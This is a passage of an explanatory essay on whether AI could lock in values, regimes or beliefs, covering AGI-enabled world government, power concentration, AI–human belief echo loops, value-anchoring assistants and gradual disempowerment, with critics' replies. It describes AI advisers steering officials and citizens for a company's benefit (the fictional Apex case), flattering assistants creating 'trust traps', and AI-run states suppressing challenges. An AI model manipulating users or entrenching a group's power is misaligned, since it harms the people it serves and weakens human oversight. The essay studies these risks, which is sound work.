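Caplan expected a world government to emerge over centuries, if at all, through peaceful unions like the European one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a route that could be much faster. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the board will control a superintelligence before anyone else has one. The board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system, in which case it would give power back only if it chose to.

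How likely an AI project is to gain lasting power depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to gain such power, because its own government has far more force and could take the company over. Other countries might pressure a government project into sharing its model by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure, since it would be stronger and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

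Forethought still favours a coalition of democracies over a single government, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. Such a coalition would guard better against an autocrat, but it is also more likely to produce a world government. Caplan would worry about a world government even if it began as a democracy, because if it decayed, there would be no free country left to compare it with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere to go.

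Under Forethought's other safeguard, the members would agree to renegotiate the project's governance after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. This would work only if those in charge could not make themselves impossible to remove before then.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's name for that danger is "lock-in escape velocity", because 10 secure years can buy the next 20, and those can buy another 40.

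The chance that a regime on this path never falls is the product of its chances of surviving each period. Suppose the risk of falling is 10% in the first period and halves in each one after that. The chance of never falling is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81,

or about 81%. If the risk stays at 10%, the chance of surviving n periods is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero.

In the halving case, more than half of the total risk comes in the first ten years, so the regime's opponents have their best chance at the beginning. Even a much weaker regime, one that started with a 50% risk and halved it each period, would have about a 29% chance of never falling.

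A regime can be certain to fall eventually even if its risk of falling keeps shrinking. This would happen if the risk were 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on, always equalling 10% divided by the number of the period. For the regime to have a chance of lasting forever, the risks must shrink fast enough for their sum over all periods to stay finite.

But "eventually" could be a very long time. Each period is twice as long as the last, so a constant 10% risk per period means the risk per year keeps falling. A regime facing that risk has roughly a one in six chance of surviving 17 periods, which add up to about 1.3 million years.

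This argument's weak point is its assumption that rulers can keep reducing their risk. They could plausibly do so for dangers they understood, such as coups, but a quiet decade would give them little evidence about dangers nobody had thought of.

MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach "escape velocity", because AGI could arrive within years or decades. By this he means that a group could secure its power for long enough to still hold it when the technology for permanent rule appears. The group's control could also widen over time, if it at first only stayed in office and later made particular laws permanent.

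### Concentrated power without a tyrant

Power might also become concentrated among very few people without anyone setting out to become a dictator. Hadshar describes three processes that could reinforce one another: deliberate power grabs, the concentration of wealth among the owners of AI, and a decline in the public's ability to understand what is happening. Her colleague Tom Davidson gives more weight to power grabs than she does.

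Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens as long as they depend on those citizens' work and taxes. If AI companies provided nearly all of the revenue, that reason would disappear. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar compared this to the resource curse, the tendency of states that live off oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money came. Another possible reason is that Norway depends less on oil. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of its revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the share matters more than the institutions, a country whose economy was run almost entirely by AI would be in a worse position than any of them.

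The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people keep their votes in today's democracies, and that nobody would quietly accept losing a right that took so long to win. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States probably wouldn't abolish the vote. She thinks elections could instead stop deciding anything important. Political parties would use AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the AI would favour those who suited the companies. Candidates would compete to offer the most generous state handouts. Voters would grow richer and have little to complain about, while a few people decided foreign policy, investment and what information the public saw.

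Her profile includes a fictional example in which a company called Apex holds three of the nine seats on a council that runs American AI development and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's models forecast economic collapse. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger is in the national interest. Apex's executives could take over openly, but they never need to.

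Power shared among rival companies and governments might survive a change of leaders better than a dictatorship would, because no single person's death would threaten it. It is less clear that this arrangement would stagnate, because the rivals would go on competing, and competition among the powerful has often led to change. The arrangement would become stable only if the number of rivals kept shrinking or if they agreed to stop competing.

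Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning but far from certain. AI might not improve fast enough to give anyone a lasting lead, ordinary regulation might spread the gains, and consumers might get models nearly as good as the companies' own. Most people with power would also lose out if one small group took control, so they have good reason to prevent it, though they would have to notice in time.

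### How likely is it?

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He says this estimate involves guesswork, but thinks a number makes disagreements clearer than a word like "serious" does. He also says how certain developments would change the probability.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
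| No condition | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide about its use | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's estimate varies 250-fold depending on political unification, but only about threefold depending on the rules on genetic screening. His numbers also imply that he gave a single world government no more than a 20% chance, because a higher chance would by itself have pushed the total above 5%. For anyone who thinks an AGI project could well become a world government, a figure closer to 25% than to 5% is therefore a better starting point. Even 25% may be too low for that case, since Caplan assumed any world government would begin democratically and have human heirs.

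Clare multiplies three guesses to estimate the chance that permanent rule will be established in roughly the next century. He gives a 25% chance that technology will make such rule possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group will then try to use it, and a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The product is about 0.3%, or roughly one in 320.

The last factor, the 5% chance of success, matters most because it has the most room to rise. Raising either 25% to 100% would only quadruple the result, to about 1.3%. Raising the chance of success to 50% would increase the result tenfold, to about 3%, and lowering it to 1% would reduce the result to about 0.06%. Clare says the true figure could be much higher or lower than 5%. The result also depends on whether the 5% applies to the whole century or to each attempt. If ten independent attempts each had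 a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%, which would raise the overall estimate to 2.5%.

MacAskill would probably raise the middle factor. He thinks it fairly likely that someone will try to stay in power indefinitely, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and much longer lives would give them a selfish reason to do it.

Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly over ten centuries, which is close to Clare's 0.3%. This agreement is a coincidence, since Caplan's figure depends mainly on world government and Clare's mainly on AI. Neither estimate includes the kind of oligarchy Hadshar describes, because such an oligarchy need not be totalitarian. Both also leave out a regime that becomes permanent in one large country without dominating the others. Clare's profile suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism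 to shape the long-term future, so his 0.3% is probably too low for all the risks he discusses. He also chose 5% for the last factor partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, and the risk would be higher if people took the low number as a reason not to resist.

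## The view that ideas could stagnate without anyone intending it

Most routes to stagnation described so far begin with someone who wants it, such as a founder protecting a constitution or a ruler protecting his position. But stagnation could also happen by accident. People might settle on a few fixed opinions because they all consult an AI that learned its opinions from them. They might also lose influence over companies and governments that replace them with AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

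### How a belief could echo between people and AI

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that people need eight hours of sleep. The developer trains the next version on a huge number of conversations, including his. When he asks the new version how much sleep people need, it answers eight hours. He takes this for a second opinion and becomes more confident, although the answer is partly based on what he said. His later messages sound more certain, and the developer trains another version on those.

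Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this feedback loop, in which AI learns people's views, repeats them to people, and learns from them again. The model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same fixed number. At each step every agent takes a new measurement, which is right on average but noisy. Each person keeps a private estimate, which is the average of her own measurements, and combines it with what the AI reports:

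combined estimate = (p × private estimate + λ₂q × AI's estimate) / (p + λ₂q)

Here p is the amount of evidence she has, q is the amount the AI seems to have, and λ₂ is people's trust in the AI. If she has taken 10 measurements, the AI reports the confidence that 1,000 would justify, and λ₂ is 0.1, she counts the AI's report as 100 measurements and gives it about 91% of the weight. The AI combines people's reports in the same way, with λ₁ as its trust in each person. Each side mistakenly treats the other as an independent source.

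One person's evidence can go around this loop many times. The AI counts a fraction λ₁ of it and reports to N − 1 people, who each count a fraction λ₂ of that. After one round, the evidence has (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ times its original weight among the users, and the next round multiplies that weight by the same factor.

If this product is 0.9, each echo is weaker than the last, and together they add up to ten times the original weight. People become overconfident, but old and new evidence gain weight about equally, so beliefs still approach the truth. If the product is 1.1, the echoes grow, and evidence from the first ten rounds keeps about 61% of the total weight however much people learn later. Qiu and colleagues proved that whenever the product exceeds 1, the group has no chance of converging on the truth. In all 15 of their numerical runs at 1.1, the group became certain of a wrong number.

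A group of 100 users with trust of 0.1 in each direction is exactly at the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The echoes neither grow nor fade. People become too confident along the way, but their beliefs still converge on the truth because new evidence keeps diluting the old. If trust rises to 0.105 each way, the product is about 1.1, which is above the threshold, so people could discount what the AI tells them by almost 90% and still end up permanently wrong.

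The theorem is about people's combined estimates. Its printed formula uses the symbol for the private estimate, but its proof tracks the combined one. A private estimate averages more and more unbiased measurements, so it always approaches the truth, and anyone in the model could get the right answer by ignoring the AI.

### How much the model proves

The theorem doesn't give the size of the permanent error, which can be tiny. With 100 users, equal trust in both directions and a product of 1.1, the equations imply that the permanent error is typically about a fiftieth of the error in a single measurement, because a hundred people's early measurements already average out close to the truth.

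The loop would do more damage if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, or if the right answer later changed. The model includes neither possibility, but its arithmetic suggests that if the answer changed after fifty rounds at a product of 1.1, all later evidence combined would get less than 1% of the weight. The second case most resembles stagnation, because people would be holding on to a belief that used to be roughly right.

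A billion users would make the threshold very easy to cross if trust did not depend on group size, but Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. A poll of millions, for example, may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gives its users a fixed total weight, the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires that this weight multiplied by people's trust in the AI exceed 1. An AI that gave its users' combined opinions as much weight as its own evidence would cause lock-in only if people trusted it more than themselves.

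Fact-checking by people and AI's ability to learn skills from sources other than human opinion also work against the loop, though Qiu and colleagues leave open how these forces would interact with it. A model can learn mathematics by checking proofs, with little reliance on human opinion about the answers, so the loop seems most likely to matter in politics, religion and morality, where there is often nothing comparable to check.

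### The loop in simulated and real conversations

Opinions on those subjects are hard to express as a single number, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The instructions presented the authority as an expert, but it took its views from the group. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum. They were whether population decline is good for future generations, whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis, the quality of public discourse since 2016, and the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending.

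Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the group converged to around 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg, for example, started in two camps averaging near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

The simulation is better evidence that opinions converge than that they become extreme, because its instructions told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which probably discouraged them from settling in the middle. One model also played every part, so opinions may have drifted towards whatever that model tends to favour. Unlike real people, the simulated people never received new evidence about their topics.

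To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers first removed near-identical messages that seemed to come from automated programs. They then used language models to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

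Qiu and colleagues expected the variety of concepts in users' messages to fall over time, and it did among GPT-4 users. Among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, variety fell across all topics combined but rose on value-laden topics. They suggest that people may have changed which tasks they gave to which model, but they doubt that this explains the difference on value-laden topics.

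They also expected variety to start falling faster whenever a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of the switch would point to the new version as the cause. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates. For one of the GPT-3.5 Turbo updates, however, most of the alternative measures showed no clear effect. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

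The researchers call this early-stage evidence and write that "we aren't yet certain why there are such drops". A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its exposure to newer conversations. If it refused more political questions, for example, users might stop asking them, and variety would fall even if the model wasn't echoing users' opinions. The data also record only what people typed, which may differ from what they believe. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, which they think AI companies are best placed to run.

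The study is some evidence that model updates affect what people talk about. It doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became harder to change, and a modest loss of diversity over one year is far less than lock-in.

### Other ways for AI to narrow what people know

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, the economists Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a related threshold using a different model, in which an AI pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve learning across a broad class of situations if it updates slowly enough, but practically none do if it updates too quickly. They also found that local AIs, trained on nearby or topic-specific data, improved learning in every situation they considered. Replacing these with a single global AI made people worse informed about at least one thing.

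An AI could also damage knowledge by giving good advice. A person who works out an answer for herself often adds a little to what everyone knows, for example by telling others what she found. If an AI answers her question accurately, she has less reason to make the effort, and the public loses her contribution. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, showed that general knowledge could eventually vanish this way while individuals kept receiving excellent personal advice. In their model, people can be worse off with a very accurate AI than with a moderately accurate one, but better ways of sharing what people discover always help.

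This collapse happens only if the AI's accuracy passes a threshold and people sharply reduce their effort in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, criticizes summaries for often omitting this condition. Someone who enjoys research, or whose job depends on it, might keep doing it however good the AI became.

The AI in these models is unbiased, but real systems may not be. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) simulated social networks in which a biased AI altered the messages of 60% of users. The long-run average opinion always moved towards the AI's bias, and it moved furthest when users were nearly evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Individuals sometimes kept changing their minds after the average had settled, so a society's overall opinion could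 stagnate even if many of its members' opinions did not.

### Assistants that hold people to their old values

Developers might try to avoid a single worldwide echo chamber by giving each person an assistant that learns from that person alone. Qiu and colleagues object that this would only shrink the echo chamber to one user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, also found that an assistant that has learned someone's values may keep that person from changing them when they otherwise would have.

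The three Google DeepMind researchers simulated 1,000 people with one assistant each and represented each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. At every step, four things move the point: random exploration, the average values of the person's social contacts, her assistant, and her own experience of which values work well in current conditions. Those conditions keep changing. The assistant models her values as a running average of her past values and pulls her towards that average.

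For one person, leaving out social contacts and random exploration, the model reduces to two rules:

change in her values = a × (assistant's picture − her values) + w × (best values − her values)

change in the assistant's picture = r × (her values − assistant's picture)

If the best values drift steadily, a person ends up trailing them by (1/w)(1 + a/r) steps, where w is the speed at which she learns from experience, a is the assistant's pull on her, and r is the speed at which the assistant updates. With w at its default of 0.05 and no pull from the assistant, she is 20 steps behind. With the default pull of 0.1 and an update speed of 0.1, she is 40 steps behind, and a pull of 0.5 would put her 120 steps behind.

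Sudden changes cause a similar delay. After a large simulated shock, people whose assistants had a weak pull recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull stayed far from the best values for the rest of the run. They kept using their assistants heavily, because people in this model judge an assistant by how closely it agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and flattery would hide any disagreement, making the trap harder to escape. But in the two-rule version above, people always catch up eventually if conditions stop changing.

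#### Double stagnation

In the basic model, conditions change whatever people do. But people also shape their own conditions through the laws they support and the behaviour they reward, so Tomašev and colleagues added institutions that move towards the population's average values. In this version, assistants slow the change in people's values, which slows institutional change and gives people less reason to change. The researchers call this "double stagnation".

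If k is the speed at which institutions respond to people, society as a whole changes at a speed of

outside speed / (1 + (k/w)(1 + a/r))

where the outside speed is the rate of change that new technology or the environment would cause by itself. Suppose k and w are both 0.05 and r is 0.1. With no pull from assistants, society changes at half the outside speed. The default pull of 0.1 reduces this to a third, and a pull of 0.5 reduces it to a seventh.

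The speed never reaches zero, so double stagnation is a severe slowdown, not lock-in. The model also has no births or deaths. Karnofsky counts the replacement of one generation by another among the main reasons societies have changed. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their results apply only over periods too short for this replacement to matter much. Young people with new assistants would have no old values for the assistants to preserve, unless they inherited their parents' settings.

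#### Normative mode collapse

People in different circumstances may need different values. A fishing village and a financial centre, for example, might do best with different attitudes to risk. "Normative mode collapse" happens when the values of such groups merge into one average that may suit none of them.

Suppose two people influence each other, and one's circumstances favour a value of +1 while the other's favour −1. If each responds as strongly to the other as to her own experience, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓. If each responds ten times as strongly to the other as to her own experience, they settle at about +0.05 and −0.05. They lose more by converging when their circumstances differ more.

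AI plays no part in this result. When conditions are steady, each assistant's picture of its user becomes accurate and the assistant stops influencing the user, so the collapse depends only on how strongly people influence one another compared with how much they learn for themselves. AI could cause a similar collapse in another way. In an extended version of the model, developers give every assistant the same constitution, which makes groups more alike even when people barely influence one another. A few companies that each wrote one set of values for all their users could therefore reduce moral variety without meaning to.

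#### The direction of change

The model assumes that everyone has an assistant, that all assistants have the same settings, and that adapting to social change is always good. If a society were abandoning human rights, a person whose assistant kept her committed to those rights would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that strong anchoring might protect people in such cases.

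Their proposed remedy has the same difficulty. They suggest assistants that reduce their pull and update faster when a user falls behind changing conditions. An assistant in the simulation can measure exactly how far behind its user is, but a real one would have to guess which values suit current conditions, and a bad guess could weaken someone's commitment to a value worth keeping.

Faster updating could also have a drawback, since Acemoglu and colleagues found that an AI that updates too quickly makes people worse at learning. Their finding concerns an AI that pools many people's beliefs about facts, so it is compatible with the result for an assistant learning a single person's values. But the same chatbot often does both jobs, and a developer who sped up its training to keep pace with users' values might also reinforce their mistakes by having the chatbot repeat them back.

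### Institutions that no longer need people

People might keep changing their minds but find that it no longer makes any difference. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a long series of ordinary improvements in AI could cause this without a coup by people or machines.

They first ask why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People control these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also influence these systems because the systems depend on them. A company, for example, has to offer terms that workers will accept. If AI becomes the more competitive choice for labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, both kinds of influence weaken.

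Competition drives the process. A manager may prefer to keep human staff, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people to eventually lose out to those who don't. Like Hadshar, they expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to neglect its citizens, but their argument doesn't depend on anyone deliberately seizing power.

People could try to use their remaining influence in one area to protect themselves in another, for example by voting for laws that reserve jobs for humans. But companies that gain from automation have a reason to spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they automate more and have more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think these links between the economy, politics and culture would make the process hard to stop.

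Only part of this scenario is stagnation. A state with capable AI might detect and head off every challenge before it became serious, or come to act mainly for its own survival. People would then have effectively no way to regain their lost influence, which is the change in power that matters most to them, even if the state reorganised itself every year.

The rest is change that people don't steer. The economy might grow very fast while producing less and less that anyone needs. AI would also speed up cultural evolution, so new styles, beliefs and movements might appear faster than ever, and people might have little say over which ones spread. Human powerlessness might be the only thing locked in, so this is closer to Bostrom's "subsequent ruination", in which competition gradually wears away what people value, than to his "permanent stagnation".

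Qiu and colleagues expect AI to slow cultural change by repeating people's ideas back to them, while Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed it up. Who is right probably depends on where AI gets its ideas. A model trained mostly on its users' opinions can keep those opinions in circulation, but AI systems that learn mainly from one another could change quickly and leave their users behind. Both could also happen at once, if most people's beliefs converged while the AI-run parts of society kept changing without them.

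### Whether people would resist

*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on reasoning about incentives, so its argument depends on its assumptions about how people would respond. The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks those assumptions are poor because such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). Societies also produce feedback in the other direction, when people notice a change, dislike it and organise against it. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict.

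He also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity". On this view, the more likely danger is a turbulent period with several possible outcomes, some of which could still include lock-in.

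People have started to notice the risk of gradual disempowerment. CBS News brought the idea to a mainstream American audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. But Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that noticing may not be enough, because AI could give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that people would find it harder to coordinate.

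Jedlička's objection also applies to the echo of beliefs. The mechanisms he lists include attachment, which could lead people to rely on AI more, and reactance, the urge to push back against pressure. In Qiu and colleagues' model, attachment would raise people's trust in the AI and reactance would lower it. If many people lost trust, the product could fall back below 1, and the echoes would then begin to fade.

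A person can stop believing a chatbot at any time, but people would have to resist disempowerment early, because a strike works only while employers still need workers. The gradual pace gives people more time to organise than a sudden takeover would, but it also means there may never be an obvious moment to begin, and their bargaining power shrinks while they wait.

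## The view that AI ends stagnation and stopping AI would cause it

Some critics think this literature focuses on the wrong danger. They expect advanced AI to speed up change so much that no ruler, constitution or set of opinions could last. Others think a civilization is more likely to stagnate because it fears AI and either gives up the technology or creates an authority powerful enough to stop everyone else from building it.

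The economist Robin Hanson holds a version of both views. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) replies to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that a group could use AGI to fix its values forever, partly because AGI need not die.

### Immortality without stability

Hanson thinks immortality adds little to MacAskill's argument. It doesn't lead to a takeover, since biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. It doesn't make values stable either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change. To lock in its values, a power would have to find another way to keep them stable and then impose them on everyone else. According to Hanson, the only scenario in MacAskill's book that comes close to this is one from Bostrom, in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than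 all of humanity combined. Hanson doubts that AI will develop like that. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

Hanson also thinks that large systems tend to rot. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he describes how adding features to a big program makes its parts depend on one another, so every later change is harder. Eventually it is easier to discard the program and write a new one. Legal codes also get more tangled with age, and old firms grow more slowly than young ones. Hanson suspects that global governance might rot for similar reasons.

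The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could avoid some of this rot by storing its original AI and reloading it, since an intact file of weights doesn't degrade. But rot in Hanson's sense comes from adapting to new circumstances, and the institution's laws and working AI systems would have to adapt as long as circumstances kept changing. His objection is therefore stronger against a regime that keeps inventing than against one that has stopped all change. Rot can also be a form of stagnation, because a program too tangled to modify stays as it is until someone replaces it, and a rotting world government would have no rival to replace it.

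More recently, Hanson has written about cultural drift, in which a culture's norms change in harmful ways because too few rival cultures are left to outcompete it. On the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that without a radical change of course, the present world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it. He expects that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find gentler ways to make cultures adapt. An endless cycle of booms and busts would be very different from a permanent regime, but MacAskill would count it as another kind of lock-in.

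### What competition leaves standing

Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his own case that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove most of what has kept societies changing, but he sees no particular reason it would stop them from attacking one another, an objection Hanson had raised on his blog.

Karnofsky suggests three ways that competition might still end. A developer a few months ahead in AI might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries in science. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving each other's territory alone. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He is far from confident that any of these will happen, and thinks most of his wider argument would hold without lock-in.

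But continued competition wouldn't necessarily keep the future open. Karnofsky distinguishes "true dynamism", in which important events remain unpredictable, from a world where military competition continues but has a predictable result. In the second world, the most productive and aggressive digital beings gradually fill the galaxy, and they may do little except pursue resources.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the rise of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should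 farm.

Assadi thinks only three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or such a large advantage for defenders that a society could ignore its rivals. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it fail, should put the chance that all three fail at 0.5³, or 12.5%. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular number, but he does argue that a person would need to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility.

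Competition could even cause stagnation. Assadi observes that technology has recently changed too fast for any one set of practices to win everywhere. If invention slowed or stopped, the practices most competitive at that level of technology could spread to every society and stay there. Hanson also accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central authorities would do so much faster. The disagreement is hard to settle because two of the three ways to escape an evolutionary future, a world government and a strong advantage for defenders, are also things that MacAskill thinks could make a regime permanent.

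### Whether early effects wash out

A more general objection is that later events will eventually wash out the effects of anything people do now. Suppose a society is either open or closed to change, and has a 10% chance of switching from one to the other each century. Starting out closed increases its chance of being closed n centuries later by

(1 − 0.1 − 0.1)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

This is 80 percentage points after one century, about 11 points after ten centuries, and about a thousandth of a point after fifty. By then, how the society began makes no practical difference.

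In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't show that it will continue. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in one slot. The obstacles that have stopped rulers from holding power permanently, such as death, rivals and new inventions, could all disappear.

In the example, removing the obstacles would cut a closed society's chance of reopening to zero. An open society would still have a 10% chance of closing each century, so its chance of staying open for fifty centuries would be only about half a percent. The starting point would again make little difference, but only because both societies would almost certainly end up closed. The objection may therefore show that present decisions have little influence on the distant future, but it doesn't show that the distant future will keep changing.

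MacAskill's reply shows only that change could end, not that it will. Even a ruler who had abolished death and controlled invention would be insecure if he had a well-armed neighbour.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends the objection for effects a billion or more years away. He argues that nobody can justifiably guess which present actions would have good effects that far ahead. To show how easily people can invent arguments for long-term benefits, he constructs one in favour of nuclear war. If a war had a 5% chance of destroying humanity but frightened the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century, humanity's chance of surviving for 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He offers the example as a warning about guessed probabilities, on which most estimates of permanent lock-in also depend.

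He approves of planning several hundred years ahead, though, so his argument doesn't count against trying to prevent three centuries of stagnation.

MacAskill thinks the objection also applies to extinction, which its supporters usually treat as an exception because its effects are obviously permanent. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilization. He also gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if no species on Earth did. If both chances are 50%, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. Someone who sees no predictable difference in value between civilizations should then consider preventing extinction about 75% less valuable than it first seems.

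### Instability on the way to AGI

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) address the nearer future. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, they argue that AGI would destabilise institutions by removing the delays that protect them. Societies have always pursued conflicting aims, but have escaped the worst consequences because bad policies took decades or centuries to do their damage, often in only one place. AGI would speed up decisions and connect economies and governments more tightly, so these conflicts could become crises before anyone had time to adapt.

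Sornette and colleagues also think moral norms are much less fixed than they look. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, many liberal democracies treated privacy and freedom of movement as nearly inviolable. During it, they accepted contact tracing and lockdowns, and people who refused to share their health data began to seem irresponsible.

Jedlička, who objects to gradual disempowerment on the grounds that societies push back, adds that they would do so in different ways. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party has much tighter control over how companies use AI, so he thinks it unlikely that the whole world would slide into the same permanent condition. His examples of organised resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike partly over AI. He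 concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect.

Both arguments make a smooth slide into stagnation less plausible, but a turbulent period can still end in a lasting settlement. One of Jedlička's own examples is the British "gauge war", in which railway companies fought over how far apart the rails should be. Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846, and most British trains still run on the gauge Parliament chose.

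Turbulence might even encourage lock-in. Forethought's essay predicts that rulers facing new weapons and highly persuasive new ideologies will have strong reasons to secure their power, at least temporarily. Widespread surveillance could help them do so, and it would be harder to oppose because it would also reduce some real dangers.

### Remedies that could become permanent

MacAskill's book proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend centuries debating what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. The book also considers international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, similar to the rules that stop a company from dominating a market. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", since people would have to make some institutions permanent to keep the rest of the future open.

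Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to enforce any of this could easily lock in its own values, and that MacAskill never considers the risk. He suspects that many people want to regulate competition between cultures because they fear their own values would lose. He exempts MacAskill, who is less sure that today's popular values are the right ones.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries most about a world government that works well. He doesn't expect existing kinds of government to manage a whole world for long. But he has long advocated futarchy, a system that chooses policies by letting people bet on which ones will achieve agreed goals. A world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself while keeping residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, even as its population comfortably dwindled to nothing. Capable AI administrators could create the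 same problem under any form of government.

Caplan had already warned about world government on the blog Econlib (2005), where he called movement towards it the great political danger. His chapter on totalitarianism describes how exaggerated fears of doomsday could persuade countries to unite under a government that then turns totalitarian, and he repeated the passage in a later Econlib post. He thinks the twentieth century shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, because countries that did nothing about poverty frequently became rich through gradual growth, while those that waged "total war" on it frequently starved.

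Caplan's warning assumes that the risks are "exaggerated". In the same post, he wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause, out of a long list of catastrophes that included AI. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has much less reason to favour inaction. Caplan wasn't very worried about his own scenario either, although he put the chance of a long-lasting totalitarian world government at 5%.

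The investor Peter Thiel makes a similar argument in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it. Thiel believes that progress outside computing has been slow for about fifty years, and he sees AI as one of the few ways out of this stagnation. Douthat pointed out that Thiel has invested in surveillance and military technology that such a ruler would find very useful.

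Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, makes the case without invoking the Antichrist. He considers a democratic world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Its chance of becoming one within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. (Somin gives 37%, which is its chance of remaining a democracy.) A federal constitution might help, but he notes that central governments tend to gain power during crises.

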